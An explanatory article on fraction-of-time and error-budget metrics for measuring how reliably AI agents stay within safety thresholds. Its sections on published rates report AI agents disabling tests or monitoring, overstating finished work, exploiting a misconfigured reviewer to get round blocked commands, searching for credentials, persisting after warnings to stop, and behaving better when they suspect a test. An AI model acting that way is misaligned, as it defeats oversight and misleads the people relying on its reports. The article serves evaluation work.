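# Fraction-of-time metrics for the reliability of deployed AI systems against safety thresholds

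## What a fraction-of-time metric is

A fraction-of-time metric is the share of an AI system's operating time, or of its test runs, in which the system stayed within a stated safety limit. A typical figure is "99.9% of hours without a policy violation." Operators of web services have long published uptime in the same form, and engineers now use such metrics for AI agents. These are language models connected to software that lets them call tools, keep track of a task and act over many steps.

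The percentage means little until evaluators have decided what to measure, where to set the threshold, how long each time window should be, and what counts as a pass for a window. Two evaluators who make these choices differently can get very different percentages from the same record of behaviour.

### From a log to a percentage

A fraction-of-time metric is calculated from a log of actions, some of which are violations. A *violation* is an action or output that breaks a stated safety rule; *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives unsafe tool actions, leaks of private data and disallowed content as examples. An action can be a violation even if it harms no one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores an agent's adherence to its constraints whether or not any harm is visible, and separately scores severity, the size of the harm a violation does. A violation also counts even if the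 final result is good. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) classes a malformed tool call from which the agent recovers as a task error, but an unauthorised disclosure as a safety failure whatever the final answer.

From the log the evaluator computes a safety score that changes over time. It can be as plain as the number of violations in the past hour. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) has a more elaborate version, in which an agent works under a contract with several constraints and its shortfall at time t is

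D(t) = Σ wᵢ (1 − σᵢ(t)) / Σ wᵢ

Here σᵢ(t) is the degree to which the agent satisfies constraint i, and wᵢ is the weight of that constraint. An agent that breaks only one of four equally weighted constraints scores 0.25. The *safety threshold* is the limit on such a quantity that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour.

The evaluator then divides the operating time into *windows*, each of which gets a single verdict, and sets a *window rule* for reaching that verdict. The rule can be strict, such as "no violation", or looser, such as "violations in at most 1% of actions". *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) illustrates the looser kind with a limit of 0.02 on the rate of unsafe actions. In one of its made-up traces, an industrial agent gives 25 recommendations, 2 of them unsafe. The rate is 0.08, so the window fails. It would also have failed with 20 unsafe recommendations, because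 a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't record how far the rate exceeded the limit. Some rules also allow for recovery. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* attaches a probability threshold, a tolerated deviation and a recovery window to its contracts, so an agent that deviates and recovers in time can still satisfy them.

What remains is counting:

compliant fraction = windows that meet the threshold / windows judged

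Some papers report the violation rate instead of the compliant fraction. *AI Agent Systems* defines this rate as an average over N cases, (1/N) Σ qᵢ. If each qᵢ is 1 for a case with a violation and 0 for a case without one, the compliant fraction is one minus the violation rate.

Before deployment there is usually no continuous operation to divide into time periods, so testers judge *episodes*, which are complete test runs. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) does this for agents that configure computer networks. After each run, the testers record what fraction of the existing services in each class (tunnels, firewalls, routes and so on) the agent damaged. A run passes only if every fraction is zero, and the main safety metric, the "damage-free run rate", is the share of runs that pass. The paper's rationale is that an agent must cause no collateral damage to a working network, so whether damage happened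 matters more than how much. A run therefore fails whether the agent breaks one tunnel or takes down the whole network.

The last component is *exposure*, the amount of operation over which failures could occur. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list miles, task-hours and tool calls as possible units and insist that a count of failures without exposure is not a rate. Seventy-two violations in a month could come from a reliable system with heavy traffic or an unreliable one that people hardly use.

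### Availability and the error budget

Fraction-of-time metrics take their form from availability, the share of time a system is working. Google Cloud (2017) gives the general formula as successful units divided by total units, where the units can be minutes of uptime or user requests. Engineers quote the result in nines, with "three nines" meaning 99.9% and "five nines" meaning 99.999%. A 99.99% target allows 52.56 minutes of downtime a year, according to Google's *Embracing Risk*.

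Web companies turned this measurement into a management tool. The chosen ratio of good events to all events is a *service-level indicator*, and the value it has to reach is a *service-level objective*, or SLO. Everyone agrees that a service should "almost always" be up; an objective, as Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017), in *The Calculus of Service Availability*, put it, supplies precise numbers for "almost always". The plain word for that number is the *target*. Whatever the target leaves over is the *error budget*, the number of failures it allows:

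B = (1 − target) × N

where N is the number of units judged. The example in Google's *Implementing SLOs* is a service that receives 3 million requests in four weeks under a target of 99.9%. Its budget is 3,000 errors, and a single outage that causes 1,500 of them uses up half.

The budget matters because the team agrees in advance on what it will do when the budget runs out. Teams commonly stop launching new features until the service is back within its target. Google warns that without such a commitment, the objective is just another figure in a report.

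A safety engineer may object to any allowance for failures. Google argues against a 100% target partly because of the cost and partly because change is the main cause of outages, so a team that must never fail can never update anything. Both points also apply to AI agents, where a new model or a rewritten prompt can cause new violations. Google also argues that each extra nine of reliability is worth less to the customer than the one before, because the many other systems between the customer and the service can fail too. This argument applies poorly to AI agents, because an unreliable home connection can hide an occasional failed page load but not a leaked medical record. For events of critical severity, *Beyond Component Testing* therefore recommends zero tolerance instead of a rate.

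### Availability is not reliability

In everyday speech a system that is up 99.9% of the time is "99.9% reliable". Engineers use the word for something else. NIST, the US standards institute, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions", in a passage that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes and then criticises for leaving "perform as required" open. In symbols, reliability over a period t is

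R(t) = the probability of no failure between 0 and t

The variable t does not have to be clock time. In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) suggest using the number of calls to an algorithm or the miles driven by an autonomous car.

One service can have higher availability than another and still be much less reliable. A service that drops out for one second every hour is up 99.97% of the time, but it never runs for a full day without failing. A service that runs for a year without a fault and then goes down for a week has an availability of only about 98% over the whole period, but anyone who needed it for a day or a month during that first year had no failure.

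A compliant fraction has the form of an availability figure, but it also gives some information about reliability. If windows are an hour long and a window complies when it contains no violation, the fraction estimates the chance of getting through an hour without a violation, which is R(t) for t = 1 hour. It does not by itself give the chance of getting through a week, because that also depends on whether the hours with violations come singly or together.

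Although the formula is the same, a web service has to run to score well, while an agent can have a perfect safety record by doing nothing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* argues for measuring availability, reliability and safety separately because stopping can preserve safety while blocking the task. An agent that its operators switch off for half the month has poor availability but commits no violations during that half.

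### Error budgets for AI agents

Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), a draft specification, uses the web scheme almost unchanged (SRE is site reliability engineering, the discipline the budgets come from). An indicator's compliance is the fraction of measurements in a time window that meet the target, and the budget is one minus the target. When the budget is used up, the software can send an alert, freeze new deployments, slow the agent down or cut it off. By default, it only sends the alert. Microsoft (2026) listed objectives and error budgets among the features when it announced its tools for governing agents in April.

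The borrowed arithmetic also gives an odd result when the target is 100%, which is the draft's default for compliance with policy over 24 hours. The budget is then zero, and the draft treats a budget as exhausted once consumption equals or exceeds the total. Read literally, this means that the budget for an objective with only that indicator would be exhausted before the agent had done anything. *ANI-Gamut* avoids the problem by putting its zero tolerance into the rule for a single run and letting the share of passing runs be any number.

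A more ambitious use of the budget comes from Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, a proposal for governing agents in large companies. They define an objective over a population of an agent's decisions and derive the budget as B = (1 − SLO) × N, with N the number of decisions. Hallucinated actions, breaches of policy, actions outside the agent's permitted scope and cost overruns all draw on it, alongside ordinary failures. The agent's autonomy a then follows the budget that is left:

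a(t) = g(B_remaining(t))

where g never decreases as the remaining budget grows. While the budget is healthy the agent may do more on its own. As the budget shrinks, more of its decisions go to human reviewers, and once it is exhausted all expansion stops.

Telukunta and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to state such a mechanism. Microsoft's draft is about a year older and already slows or isolates an agent with an empty budget, so the new part is the gradual scale and, above all, the widening of autonomy. Within a fixed period, the remaining budget is largest on the first day, when the operator knows least about the agent, so the equation, read literally, gives the agent the most autonomy at the start. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's principle that an agent earns its autonomy. The equation also has no term for severity. The paper's three empirical studies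 classify published failures, tools and deployments. They support the paper's claim that governance is lagging, but they don't test whether agents under a budget rule do less harm.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) gives the error budget a smaller role. It treats autonomy as a privilege that money, risk and human attention jointly limit, and it counts error budget consumption as one part of risk, along with security exposure and whether an action can be undone. Its formula for choosing a plan subtracts the expected loss from failure as a separate term, so an operator who uses it has to estimate the loss from failures as well as count them. In Google's *AI in SRE*, software checks the status of an error budget before an AI agent touches a live system, but that budget appears to track the service that the agent is repairing rather than the agent's own record.

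### Two invented logs

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, illustrate these definitions. Each runs for 720 hours (30 days) at 100 actions an hour and commits 72 violations.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 72,000 | 72,000 |
| Violations | 72 | 72 |
| When they occur | one in every tenth hour (hours 10, 20 … 720) | all 72 in hour 350 |
| Actions that comply | 71,928 (99.9%) | 71,928 (99.9%) |

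With a target of 99.9% compliant actions, the error budget for the month is 0.001 × 72,000 = 72 violations. Each system has exactly 72, so both just meet the target. A monthly report that gave only the share of compliant actions would show the same figure for both.

Under a rule like the one in CASE, A's autonomy would shrink a little every ten hours, and half its budget would be gone by hour 360. B would keep its full autonomy for 349 hours and lose all of it in the next hour. If B's operator checked the budget once a day, they would see the loss only after the last violation, too late to prevent any of them.

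Counting the actions that broke a rule does not distinguish A from B. Counting good hours does, but which system ranks as more reliable depends on the window rule and the length of the window. If a good hour is one with no violation, B leads with 719 good hours to A's 648. B ran for two weeks without a violation, had one bad hour, and then ran for two more weeks without one, while A never had more than nine clean hours between bad hours. If a good hour is one in which at most 1% of actions broke a rule, A leads by 720 to 719, because 72 of B's 100 actions in hour 350 broke the rules. A's lead under this second rule disappears if the windows are a week long.

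## What to count: clock time, intervals, requests or users

Changing the window rule alone reversed the order of A and B. The result can also change with the score, the threshold, the denominator, and the treatment of time when the system was idle or unmonitored. The last two are easier to overlook.

Operators of ordinary computer services face similar choices. In *Nines are not enough*, Mogul and Wilkes (2019), both of Google, discuss the promise that a rented virtual machine will be up for at least 99.99% of every month. "Up" could mean that the machine exists, that it is running an operating system, or that people can reach it from the internet. Slow performance may or may not count as an outage, and the month may be a calendar month or a rolling thirty days. Mogul and Wilkes call such targets "insanely hard to specify". A target for safe behaviour has the same ambiguities, and people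 also disagree about what is safe.

### The score and the threshold

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, show how much depends on the threshold. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had Astra generate a new final turn, with software simulating the tools. An automated monitor then graded each result for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

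Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above. If unacceptable behaviour begins at level 3, 99.94% of the tasks complied. But another 13.62% of tasks drew a flag at level 1 or 2, which cover behaviour such as overstated confidence. If those flags also count as violations, the compliant fraction for the same model, tasks and monitor is about 86%.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than Astra at both thresholds. Astra had 53% fewer flags at level 3 and 30% fewer at levels 1 and 2, so the choice of threshold changes the size of the improvement but not the ranking. The ranking would reverse on a score that counted only flags for searching for credentials, which became more common with Astra. OpenAI also raised the number of categories it tracks from 6 to 11, so comparing these rates with those in its earlier reports is risky.

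A pass-or-fail verdict can lose a lot of detail. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) studied how Google measures the availability of its office software, including Gmail and Drive. Google's contract with customers counted the service as down when more than 5% of user requests failed. Under that rule, an error rate of 5.1% counts the same as 99%, and 5% the same as 0.0001%. Engineers could cut errors from 90% to 10% during an outage and see no change in the metric.

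### Clock time, intervals and requests

Hauer and colleagues surveyed companies and found that they counted availability in different units. Microsoft divided the time its office software was up by total time. Amazon's cloud business calculated an error rate for every five minutes and averaged these rates over the month. Gmail had previously used the share of requests that succeeded, and Slack used an average based on how many users an incident affected.

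With clock time, a minute at four in the morning counts as much as a minute at noon, although far fewer people are using the service. Mogul and Wilkes give the example of a retailer, for whom an outage on Black Friday is much worse than one on a quiet day. The evaluator must also decide when the whole system counts as down. Large services almost never fail for everybody at once, and a service with hundreds of millions of users is always failing for somebody. Hauer and colleagues once traced a Gmail failure to a single user who had connected so many outside services to the account that they overwhelmed it. It would be unreasonable to call that a Gmail outage. An AI developer has a similar problem when one user spends all day trying to make an agent misbehave.

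Averaging over fixed intervals, as Amazon did, avoids the all-or-nothing classification, but every interval still has the same weight. Suppose 10,000 requests arrive in one interval and all succeed, and 10 arrive in the next and 5 fail. The average success rate of the two intervals is 75%, although 99.95% of requests succeeded.

Counting requests removes that distortion but introduces another, because the busiest users dominate the result. In one Google product, 99% of active users made fewer than 100 requests each over the period Hauer and colleagues examined. The other 1% made 62% of all requests, so a success ratio for that product mostly reflects their experience.

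People also change how many requests they make when something goes wrong. If a service is down for three hours and then up for three, users might make 100 requests while it is down and 900 while it is up. The success ratio is then 90%, even though the service was down half the time. Software often sends more requests when something goes wrong. One Gmail customer with more than 100,000 users had a much lower success ratio than other customers because a handful of its users had switched on an outside application that could not copy large mailboxes and kept retrying without a pause. Those users could still read their email, and nearly everyone else at the company was unaffected.

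An operator can keep users' habits from affecting the metric by sending its own test requests at regular intervals. Google tried this for years but never got the test requests to resemble real work closely enough, because real searches can cover a few documents or millions. Safety testers who send an agent a fixed set of prompts have the same problem. OpenAI's replay of old Codex tasks is one way around it, since those tasks at least came from real users.

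### User-uptime

The replacement that Hauer and colleagues propose is *user-uptime*. It takes each user's own requests as the test of whether the service was working for that user:

user-uptime = Σ uptime(u) / Σ (uptime(u) + downtime(u))

where both sums run over all users u. To find a user's uptime and downtime, the evaluator looks at the gaps between consecutive requests. If the first of two requests succeeded, the time until the second is uptime. If it failed, the time is downtime. Gaps longer than a cut-off are inactive and count as neither. Google set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of the gaps between requests, which was 30 minutes for Gmail, and found that multiples of it made little difference to the result.

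An invented morning for one Gmail user shows how it works:

| Request | Outcome | Minutes to next request | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | success | 10 | up |
| 9:10 | success | 10 | up |
| 9:20 | failure | 1 | down |
| 9:21 | failure | 1 | down |
| 9:22 | failure | 3 | down |
| 9:25 | success | 15 | up |
| 9:40 | success | 200 | inactive |
| 13:00 | success | 10 | up |
| 13:10 | success | – | – |

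The user had 45 minutes of uptime and 5 of downtime, so user-uptime is 90%. The success ratio is only 6 out of 9, or 67%, because the user retried twice in quick succession. If the evaluator treats the long break as uptime, user-uptime rises to 98%.

User-uptime can also be lower than the success rate. *User Uptime in Practice* (Mukherji, 2021), which describes Pinterest's move from success rate to user-uptime, includes a small example in which uptime is 25% although two out of three requests succeeded. User-uptime does give a steadier estimate of how long people were without the service. Hauer and colleagues repeatedly simulated an hour with a 15-minute outage for 10,000 users. Both measures centred on the correct 75%, but user-uptime varied less from run to run. When the simulated users retried failed requests, the success rate fell below 75%, but user-uptime did not.

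Hauer and colleagues' measure adds up all users' minutes before dividing, so a user who is active for ten hours counts ten times as much as one who is active for one hour. The measure therefore doesn't quite weigh each user equally, although they say it does. Sending requests faster doesn't increase a user's weight, because no user can collect more than sixty minutes in an hour. To weigh users equally, an evaluator would have to calculate each user's fraction first and then average the fractions.

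The inactivity cut-off can also miss downtime when a failure makes a user give up. If a user's request fails at 9:20 and they don't try again until the afternoon, the whole gap counts as inactive and adds no downtime. A success ratio would at least record one failure.

User-uptime only partly carries over to AI safety. An outage lasts, so it makes sense to assume that a service is still down until a request succeeds, but a violation is usually a single event. If an agent leaks a password at 10:00 and the user's next request succeeds at 10:02, the formula records two minutes of unsafe time. If the user takes a break and sends that request at 10:25 instead, it records 25 minutes. The leak is the same in both cases, and it doesn't end when the next request succeeds. It is still worth tracking users separately and excluding time when they were away.

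The effect of the denominator on A and B depends on who was using them. Suppose each has 100 users and every user accounts for one action an hour.

| What the evaluator counts | What weighs most | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock hours with no violation | quiet hours, relative to how little happens in them | 90% | 99.86% |
| Actions that comply | the busiest users, and software that retries | 99.9% | 99.9% |
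| User time, labelled as in user-uptime | users who stay active longest | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Users with no violation all month | no one; each user counts once | 28% to 99% | 28% |

User time matches the share of actions here only because the actions are evenly spaced and the cut-off for inactivity is longer than an hour. With Gmail's 30-minute cut-off, every gap would count as inactive, leaving no user time from which to compute a fraction.

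In the last row, B's 72 violations affected 72 different people, because they all fell in one hour when each user had a single action. A's could have affected 72 people once each or one person 72 times, and the log doesn't show which. An operator who does not record which user each action was for cannot report the share of users who were treated safely, even if the log is otherwise complete.

### What counts as an hour of operation

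A web service's operating time can be measured on one clock, but an AI agent may run as hundreds of copies, and some agents start others. In late September OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer and often delegate work to subagents. If a dot spends an hour supervising five subagents, the evaluator can count that as one hour of operation or six.

Suppose that A and B each consist of ten copies, and each copy takes 10 actions an hour. By clock time, A still has 72 bad hours out of 720, so 90% comply. *Agent-hours* count one hour for every running copy, which gives 7,200 hours of operation. Each of A's violations makes only one agent-hour bad, so 99% comply. The figure for B hardly changes, because B's 72 violations in hour 350 must involve at least 8 of the 10 copies, so between 99.86% and 99.89% of its agent-hours comply. Changing the unit removes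 most of A's disadvantage even though every action is the same.

The effect grows with more copies. If A were a hundred copies each taking one action an hour, every agent-hour would contain one action and A would score 99.9%. An operator who reports agent-hours can therefore improve the figure by splitting the same work among more copies. If the operator reports clock hours instead, a system that doubles its traffic will have more bad hours even if its rate of violations per action stays constant.

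Clock hours suit a hospital or a bank that is affected by the combined behavior of all the copies. Agent-hours are better for comparing two models, if the copies do similar amounts of work. Readers need the number of copies and the number of actions to convert between the two figures.

### Refused and blocked actions

Refusing a harmful request breaks no rule, so an evaluator who counts refusals as actions raises the agent's share of compliant actions. Suppose someone sends A another 28,000 obviously harmful requests during the month and it refuses them all. Its share of compliant actions rises from 99.9% to 99.93%, although it committed the same 72 violations against everyone else. The evaluator can prevent this by counting refusals separately.

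Blocked actions are harder to count. In Codex's Auto-review safeguard, a second model checks certain commands before they run and can block them. OpenAI began each test of its models just after a denial, and a model failed if it tried something very similar or exploited a badly configured reviewer to get round the block. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5% of the tests at its highest reasoning setting. Nearly all of those failures were retries, and it exploited the configuration in only 0.3% of cases. Astra had no failures. For dots, OpenAI reports how often the agent *completed* a prohibited action, which was 0%.

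An evaluator could defend counting all attempted violations or only completed ones. An attempt that a safeguard stops is still evidence about the agent, which matters because the safeguard may not be there next time. The people the rule protects care about completed violations. An operator does better to publish both fractions, because a reader who sees only the fraction for completed violations can't tell a well-behaved agent from a badly behaved one behind a good filter.

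The filter can change a rate considerably. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately difficult office tasks with and without a policy that requires the agent to ask before certain actions. This policy is on by default for users. Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes was 18.8% without the policy and 8.0% with it. Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

The evaluator also needs a rule for counting repeated attempts. An agent that submits the same forbidden command fifty times has made fifty attempts from one decision, much like the application that kept retrying large mailboxes. Counting them as one attempt keeps a single agent from dominating the fleet's figures, but the evaluator should then record the repetition separately.

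### Idle and unmonitored time

A safety metric that divides by calendar time counts every hour the agent is switched off as safe. If the operator had shut B down straight after hour 350 and left it off for the rest of the month, B would have complied in 719 of 720 calendar hours (99.86%), the same as if it had kept running without fault. But it would have complied in 349 of the 350 hours it ran (99.71%). A would gain much more from being switched off, since an extra month off would raise its figure from 90% to 95%.

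Time when the agent is switched off is best left out of the safety fraction and reported as availability. Waiting time is harder to classify, because an always-on agent may spend most of the day waiting for an email but can still act at any moment. OpenAI faced a similar problem when it tested Astra with simulated time budgets, a clock and a tool for waiting. The tests measured how often the model persisted after being warned to stop. The rate was 17.2% with a four-minute budget and 15.0% with a one-year budget. OpenAI cautions that the lower rate may reflect reduced engagement, because the model spent less simulated time on its tasks in the one-year setting. To exclude long waits, an evaluator can use the method behind Gmail's 30-minute cut-off and base the cut-off on the agent's own pattern of activity.

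Hours when the agent was running unmonitored need different treatment, because dropping them is harmless only if the agent behaved the same way in them as in the rest. Suppose B's monitoring failed for 20 hours, including hour 350, leaving 700 logged hours without a violation. B scores 100% if the evaluator drops the missing hours or assumes they were safe, and 97.2% if the evaluator assumes they were all unsafe. The true figure, 99.86%, lies between the two, and publishing both scores is more honest than choosing one.

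There is good reason to doubt that the missing hours are typical. OpenAI lists disabling a monitoring system among its examples of level 3 behaviour, and this violation itself creates unmonitored time. A metric that drops such time would overstate the reliability of an agent that disabled its monitoring. Partial monitoring raises the same concern on a larger scale. OpenAI says it monitors for misalignment whenever Astra is used with tools, so conversations without tools need to be accounted for separately.

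Some violations also go unrecorded even when people are watching. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 software projects, counts misalignment only where the developer's objection made it visible. This is a reasonable way to find failures that matter to users, but it counts a session as clean if the agent broke a rule and nobody noticed. Automated judges detect more violations but also make errors.

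### Published violation rates

Few organisations publish violation rates for AI systems in real use, and their denominators differ. Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems, examined 8,600 coding sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and from its own staff's work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), it reports severe "monitor evasion" in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and severe "overselling" in 1.8%. Monitor evasion means the agent weakened a check on its work without permission, for example by disabling tests. Overselling means it made its work look more complete or better tested than it was. Cases counted as severe if they were blatant or had serious consequences.

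The window here is a whole session, and a single instance makes the session fail. A false claim counts as overselling even if the agent corrects it three turns later. The judge had to treat anything uncertain as not severe, so the severity label errs in the agent's favour.

A reader can't work out the share of sessions free of both behaviours. It was about 98.1% if the two always occurred together and 96.3% if they never did. The denominator is also uncertain, because the 1.9% refers to SWE-chat in the introduction but to all 8,600 transcripts in the conclusion. The paper also gives no rate per action or per hour.

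A more basic weakness of the monitor evasion figure is that it counts many sessions as compliant even though they had no review process for the agent to evade. The rate among sessions where evasion was possible must be higher, but Transluce doesn't report how many there were. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules, which gave the agent more rules to break. This differs from the success ratio, which the busiest Gmail users dominated by making more requests.

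How people use a model also affects the rate of misbehaviour they see. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, cautions that its author runs agents for long periods without supervision on very hard tasks, which probably makes misbehaviour more common and easier to see. Someone who checks every step would get a different rate from the same model. Transluce similarly warns against using its figures to compare models, because each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions.

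OpenAI's rate of 0.063% for Astra (34 flags in 54,218 tasks) is a forecast from a simulation of deployment. Its unit is the last turn of a task. All the tasks came from OpenAI employees and had at least one tool call and a workspace that OpenAI could reconstruct. A reader can't derive a rate per session, because the earlier turns came from the original conversations and Astra had no chance to go wrong in them. A reader also can't derive a rate per hour, per user or for the public. OpenAI advises against reading the result as a direct measure of safety outside the company. Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, against 0.76% in the original traffic, and a model that suspects a test may behave better.

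Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) reports that earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognise as disallowed in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. The card describes these as a few rare instances, which would imply at least a few hundred thousand interactions. But an "interaction" could be a message, a tool call or a session with hundreds of steps, and the percentage means something different in each case. The numerator also leaves out any violation that the model didn't appear to recognise as one, so subtracting the figure from 100% doesn't give the compliant fraction.

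The whole difference between these numbers could come from counting turns in one case and sessions in the other, so they don't show that OpenAI's agent is about thirty times safer than the ones Transluce studied. If a session has thirty turns, and each independently has OpenAI's 0.063% chance of a severe flag, then about 1.9% of sessions would contain at least one. That equals Transluce's figure for monitor evasion, though the match is a coincidence, since the two organisations define severity differently and studied different models. Neither publication gives the number of turns per session, which a reader would need to work out how much of the difference comes from the choice of unit.

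## How window length changes the result

The compliant fraction changes between hourly, daily and weekly windows by an amount that depends on the window rule and on whether violations come singly or in bursts. The change is easiest to calculate when the rule is "no violation" and violations are independent.

### Independent violations

Suppose violations arrive at an average rate of λ per hour, and one violation makes another neither more nor less likely. Cut a window of w hours into n short slices. Each slice has a violation with a probability of about λw/n, so the chance that all n slices are clean is (1 − λw/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

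P(no violation in the window) = exp(−λw)

This is the Poisson formula for the probability of no events. *Statistics*, a chapter from a book on defects in computer chips, uses it for flaws in an area of silicon rather than violations in a period of time.

Systems A and B both average 0.1 violations an hour. If their violations had been independent, the formula would give these results:

| Window | Expected violations | Windows with none |
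|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 8 hours | 0.8 | 44.9% |
| 1 day | 2.4 | 9.1% |
| 1 week | 16.8 | about 1 in 20 million |

A day is clean only if all 24 of its hours are. If the hours are independent, the share of clean days is the share of clean hours raised to the 24th power. When 90% of hours are clean, only about 8% of days are then clean, and an operator could truthfully report either figure.

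Window length also determines how strict a target is. To keep 99.9% of hours clean, an agent can commit one violation every 1,000 hours, or about one every six weeks. To keep 99.9% of days clean, it can commit only one every 1,000 days. Two agents advertised as 99.9% clean could therefore have violation rates that differ by a factor of 24 if one is measured by the hour and the other by the day.

### Why clustering raises the clean fraction

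An AI agent's violations are unlikely to be independent, because one cause can produce many of them. In an example from Google, a faulty software release makes every request fail for four hours, causing 14,066 errors before engineers withdraw it. A badly rewritten prompt could likewise make an agent commit many violations.

Tests of agents provide some evidence of clustering. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a user's workspace, checks for signs of unsafe behaviour at several checkpoints in each run. Of 4,461 unsafe runs, 4,360 (98%) had signs at two or more checkpoints, and 87% at three or more. This is only weak evidence that separate violations cluster, because a single unsafe decision can leave traces in the plan, the action and the result. But a tester who counted every sign as an independent event would expect far too few clean runs.

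Clustering raises the share of clean windows even when the total number of violations stays the same. An agent that commits 0.2 violations an hour on half of its days and none on the other half still averages 0.1 an hour. About 90.9% of its hours are clean, barely more than the 90.5% for a constant rate. But 50.4% of its days are clean, compared with 9.1% for a constant rate, because the violations fall on fewer days and a day with several violations counts as only one failed day.

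*Statistics* proves the general result with a tangent line. Let v be the expected number of violations in a window, which now varies from window to window, and let m be its average. The curve exp(−v) bends upwards, so it never falls below its tangent at m:

exp(−v) ≥ exp(−m) − (v − m) exp(−m)

Averaging both sides over all the windows removes the last term, because the average of v − m is zero. The left side is then the clean fraction with a varying rate, and the right side is the clean fraction with a constant rate. Variation in the rate can therefore raise the clean fraction but never lower it.

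Chip manufacturers deal with the same effect when they predict how many of their chips will work. They often use the formula

P(no defect) = (1 + m/α)^(−α)

where m is the average number of defects per chip and a smaller α means stronger clustering. UMBC's *Test Economics*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, works through a case with one defect per chip on average. With independent defects, 37% of chips are clean. With α at 0.5, which the slides call typical of a large chip, 58% are. Applied to an agent that averages 2.4 violations a day, the same α gives 42% clean days instead of 9%.

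According to the slides, it is fortunate that real defects cluster. This is true for the manufacturer, because throwing away a chip with five defects costs no more than throwing away a chip with one. But five leaked medical records are worse than one, even if all five leak on the same day.

Clustering also makes it unsafe to estimate the number of violations from the clean fraction. B had 99.86% clean hours. Setting exp(−λw) equal to that fraction and solving for λ gives about one violation a month, but B committed 72. The same calculation for A gives 76, which is close to the actual number. The clean fraction depends on the number of bad hours, so it gives a good estimate of the number of violations only when each bad hour contains about one.

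Readers can check whether bad hours cluster by comparing the daily fraction with the hourly fraction raised to the 24th power. B's bad hours show no clustering, since 99.86% to the 24th power is 96.7%, the same as its actual share of clean days. B's violations cluster only within a single hour, which can be seen from the number of violations but not from either fraction.

### Two window rules on the same logs

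The next table applies two window rules to the logs of A and B. The weekly row uses the four complete weeks in the 30 days.

| Window | No violation: A | No violation: B | At most 1% of actions: A | At most 1% of actions: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 90% | 99.86% | 100% | 99.86% |
| Day | 0% | 96.7% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Week | 0% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

Under "no violation", A has no clean days, although the formula for independent violations predicts about three in the month. A's violations are evenly spaced, so every ten-hour stretch contains one. Even spacing lowers the clean fraction below the formula's prediction, whereas clustering raises it. B has one window with a violation at every window length, and that window is a larger share of the total when there are fewer, longer windows.

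Under this rule, lengthening the window can never improve a score if the short windows fit exactly into the long ones. For example, every clean day contains 24 clean hours, and bad days can contain clean hours too, so the share of clean hours is at least as high as the share of clean days.

Under the looser rule, lengthening the window can raise the score. B's 72 violations make up 72% of the actions in their hour, 3% in their day and 0.43% in their week. The week passes because it also contains 16,728 acceptable actions. This *dilution* hides a burst of V violations once the window contains at least V/q actions, where q is the share of violations the rule allows. For B, that is 72/0.01 = 7,200 actions, or three days. An operator who judged B in three-day windows would therefore report 100% compliance for a month that included an hour in which most of the agent's actions were violations.

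Dilution can also work against the operator. An agent that breaks the rules in 4% of its actions during every other hour, and none in between, passes half of its hours. But its daily rate is 2%, which is above the limit, so it fails every day. As the window grows to cover the whole log, a rule about the share of violations gives a single pass or fail. Long windows therefore favour agents whose overall rate is below the limit and penalise those above it.

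The looser rule becomes stricter when windows are short, because "at most 1%" allows no violations in a window with fewer than 100 actions. A scores 100% with hourly windows because each hour contains 100 actions, so one violation is exactly 1%. In a half-hour window with 50 actions, one violation is 2% and the window fails, so A would score 95%.

Longer windows also mean fewer windows in a month, so a percentage target may leave no room for a bad one. Google Cloud's *Concepts in service monitoring* describes a target of 99% good minutes over 30 days, which allows 432 bad minutes out of 43,200. These can be consecutive, so an agent could break the rules in every action for just over seven hours and still meet the target. Google Cloud warns that targets of this kind can hide bursts. A target of 99% good *days* over the same period would allow 0.3 of a bad day, which in practice means none.

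High targets need even more windows. The monitoring company Coralogix calculates in *Design reliable SLOs* that a service needs more than 1,000 units in the period to still meet a 99.9% target after one failure. A 30-day month has only 720 hours, so B's single bad hour is enough to miss a target of 99.9% clean hours, and any agent that meets the target that month had no bad hours at all.

A compliant fraction therefore can't be interpreted without the window length and the window rule, and both are easy to choose after seeing the log. The operators of A and B could each truthfully report that "our agent stayed within its safety threshold in 100% of weeks". B's operator could switch to clean days and lead by 96.7% to 0%. A's operator could take the lead by keeping the looser rule and reporting by the day. Fixing the window and the rule before the period begins prevents this selection, although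 it doesn't make the chosen window the right one.

### The worst window of every length

Reporting every window length at once also limits selection. Hauer and colleagues developed a method for this because their engineers could not tell from a monthly figure what kind of failure had occurred. Ten seconds of failure every hour and six hours of failure once a quarter give almost the same quarterly availability, but only the second leaves users without the service for most of a working day.

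Their measure is the *minimal cumulative ratio* (MCR), the share of good service in the worst window of a given length:

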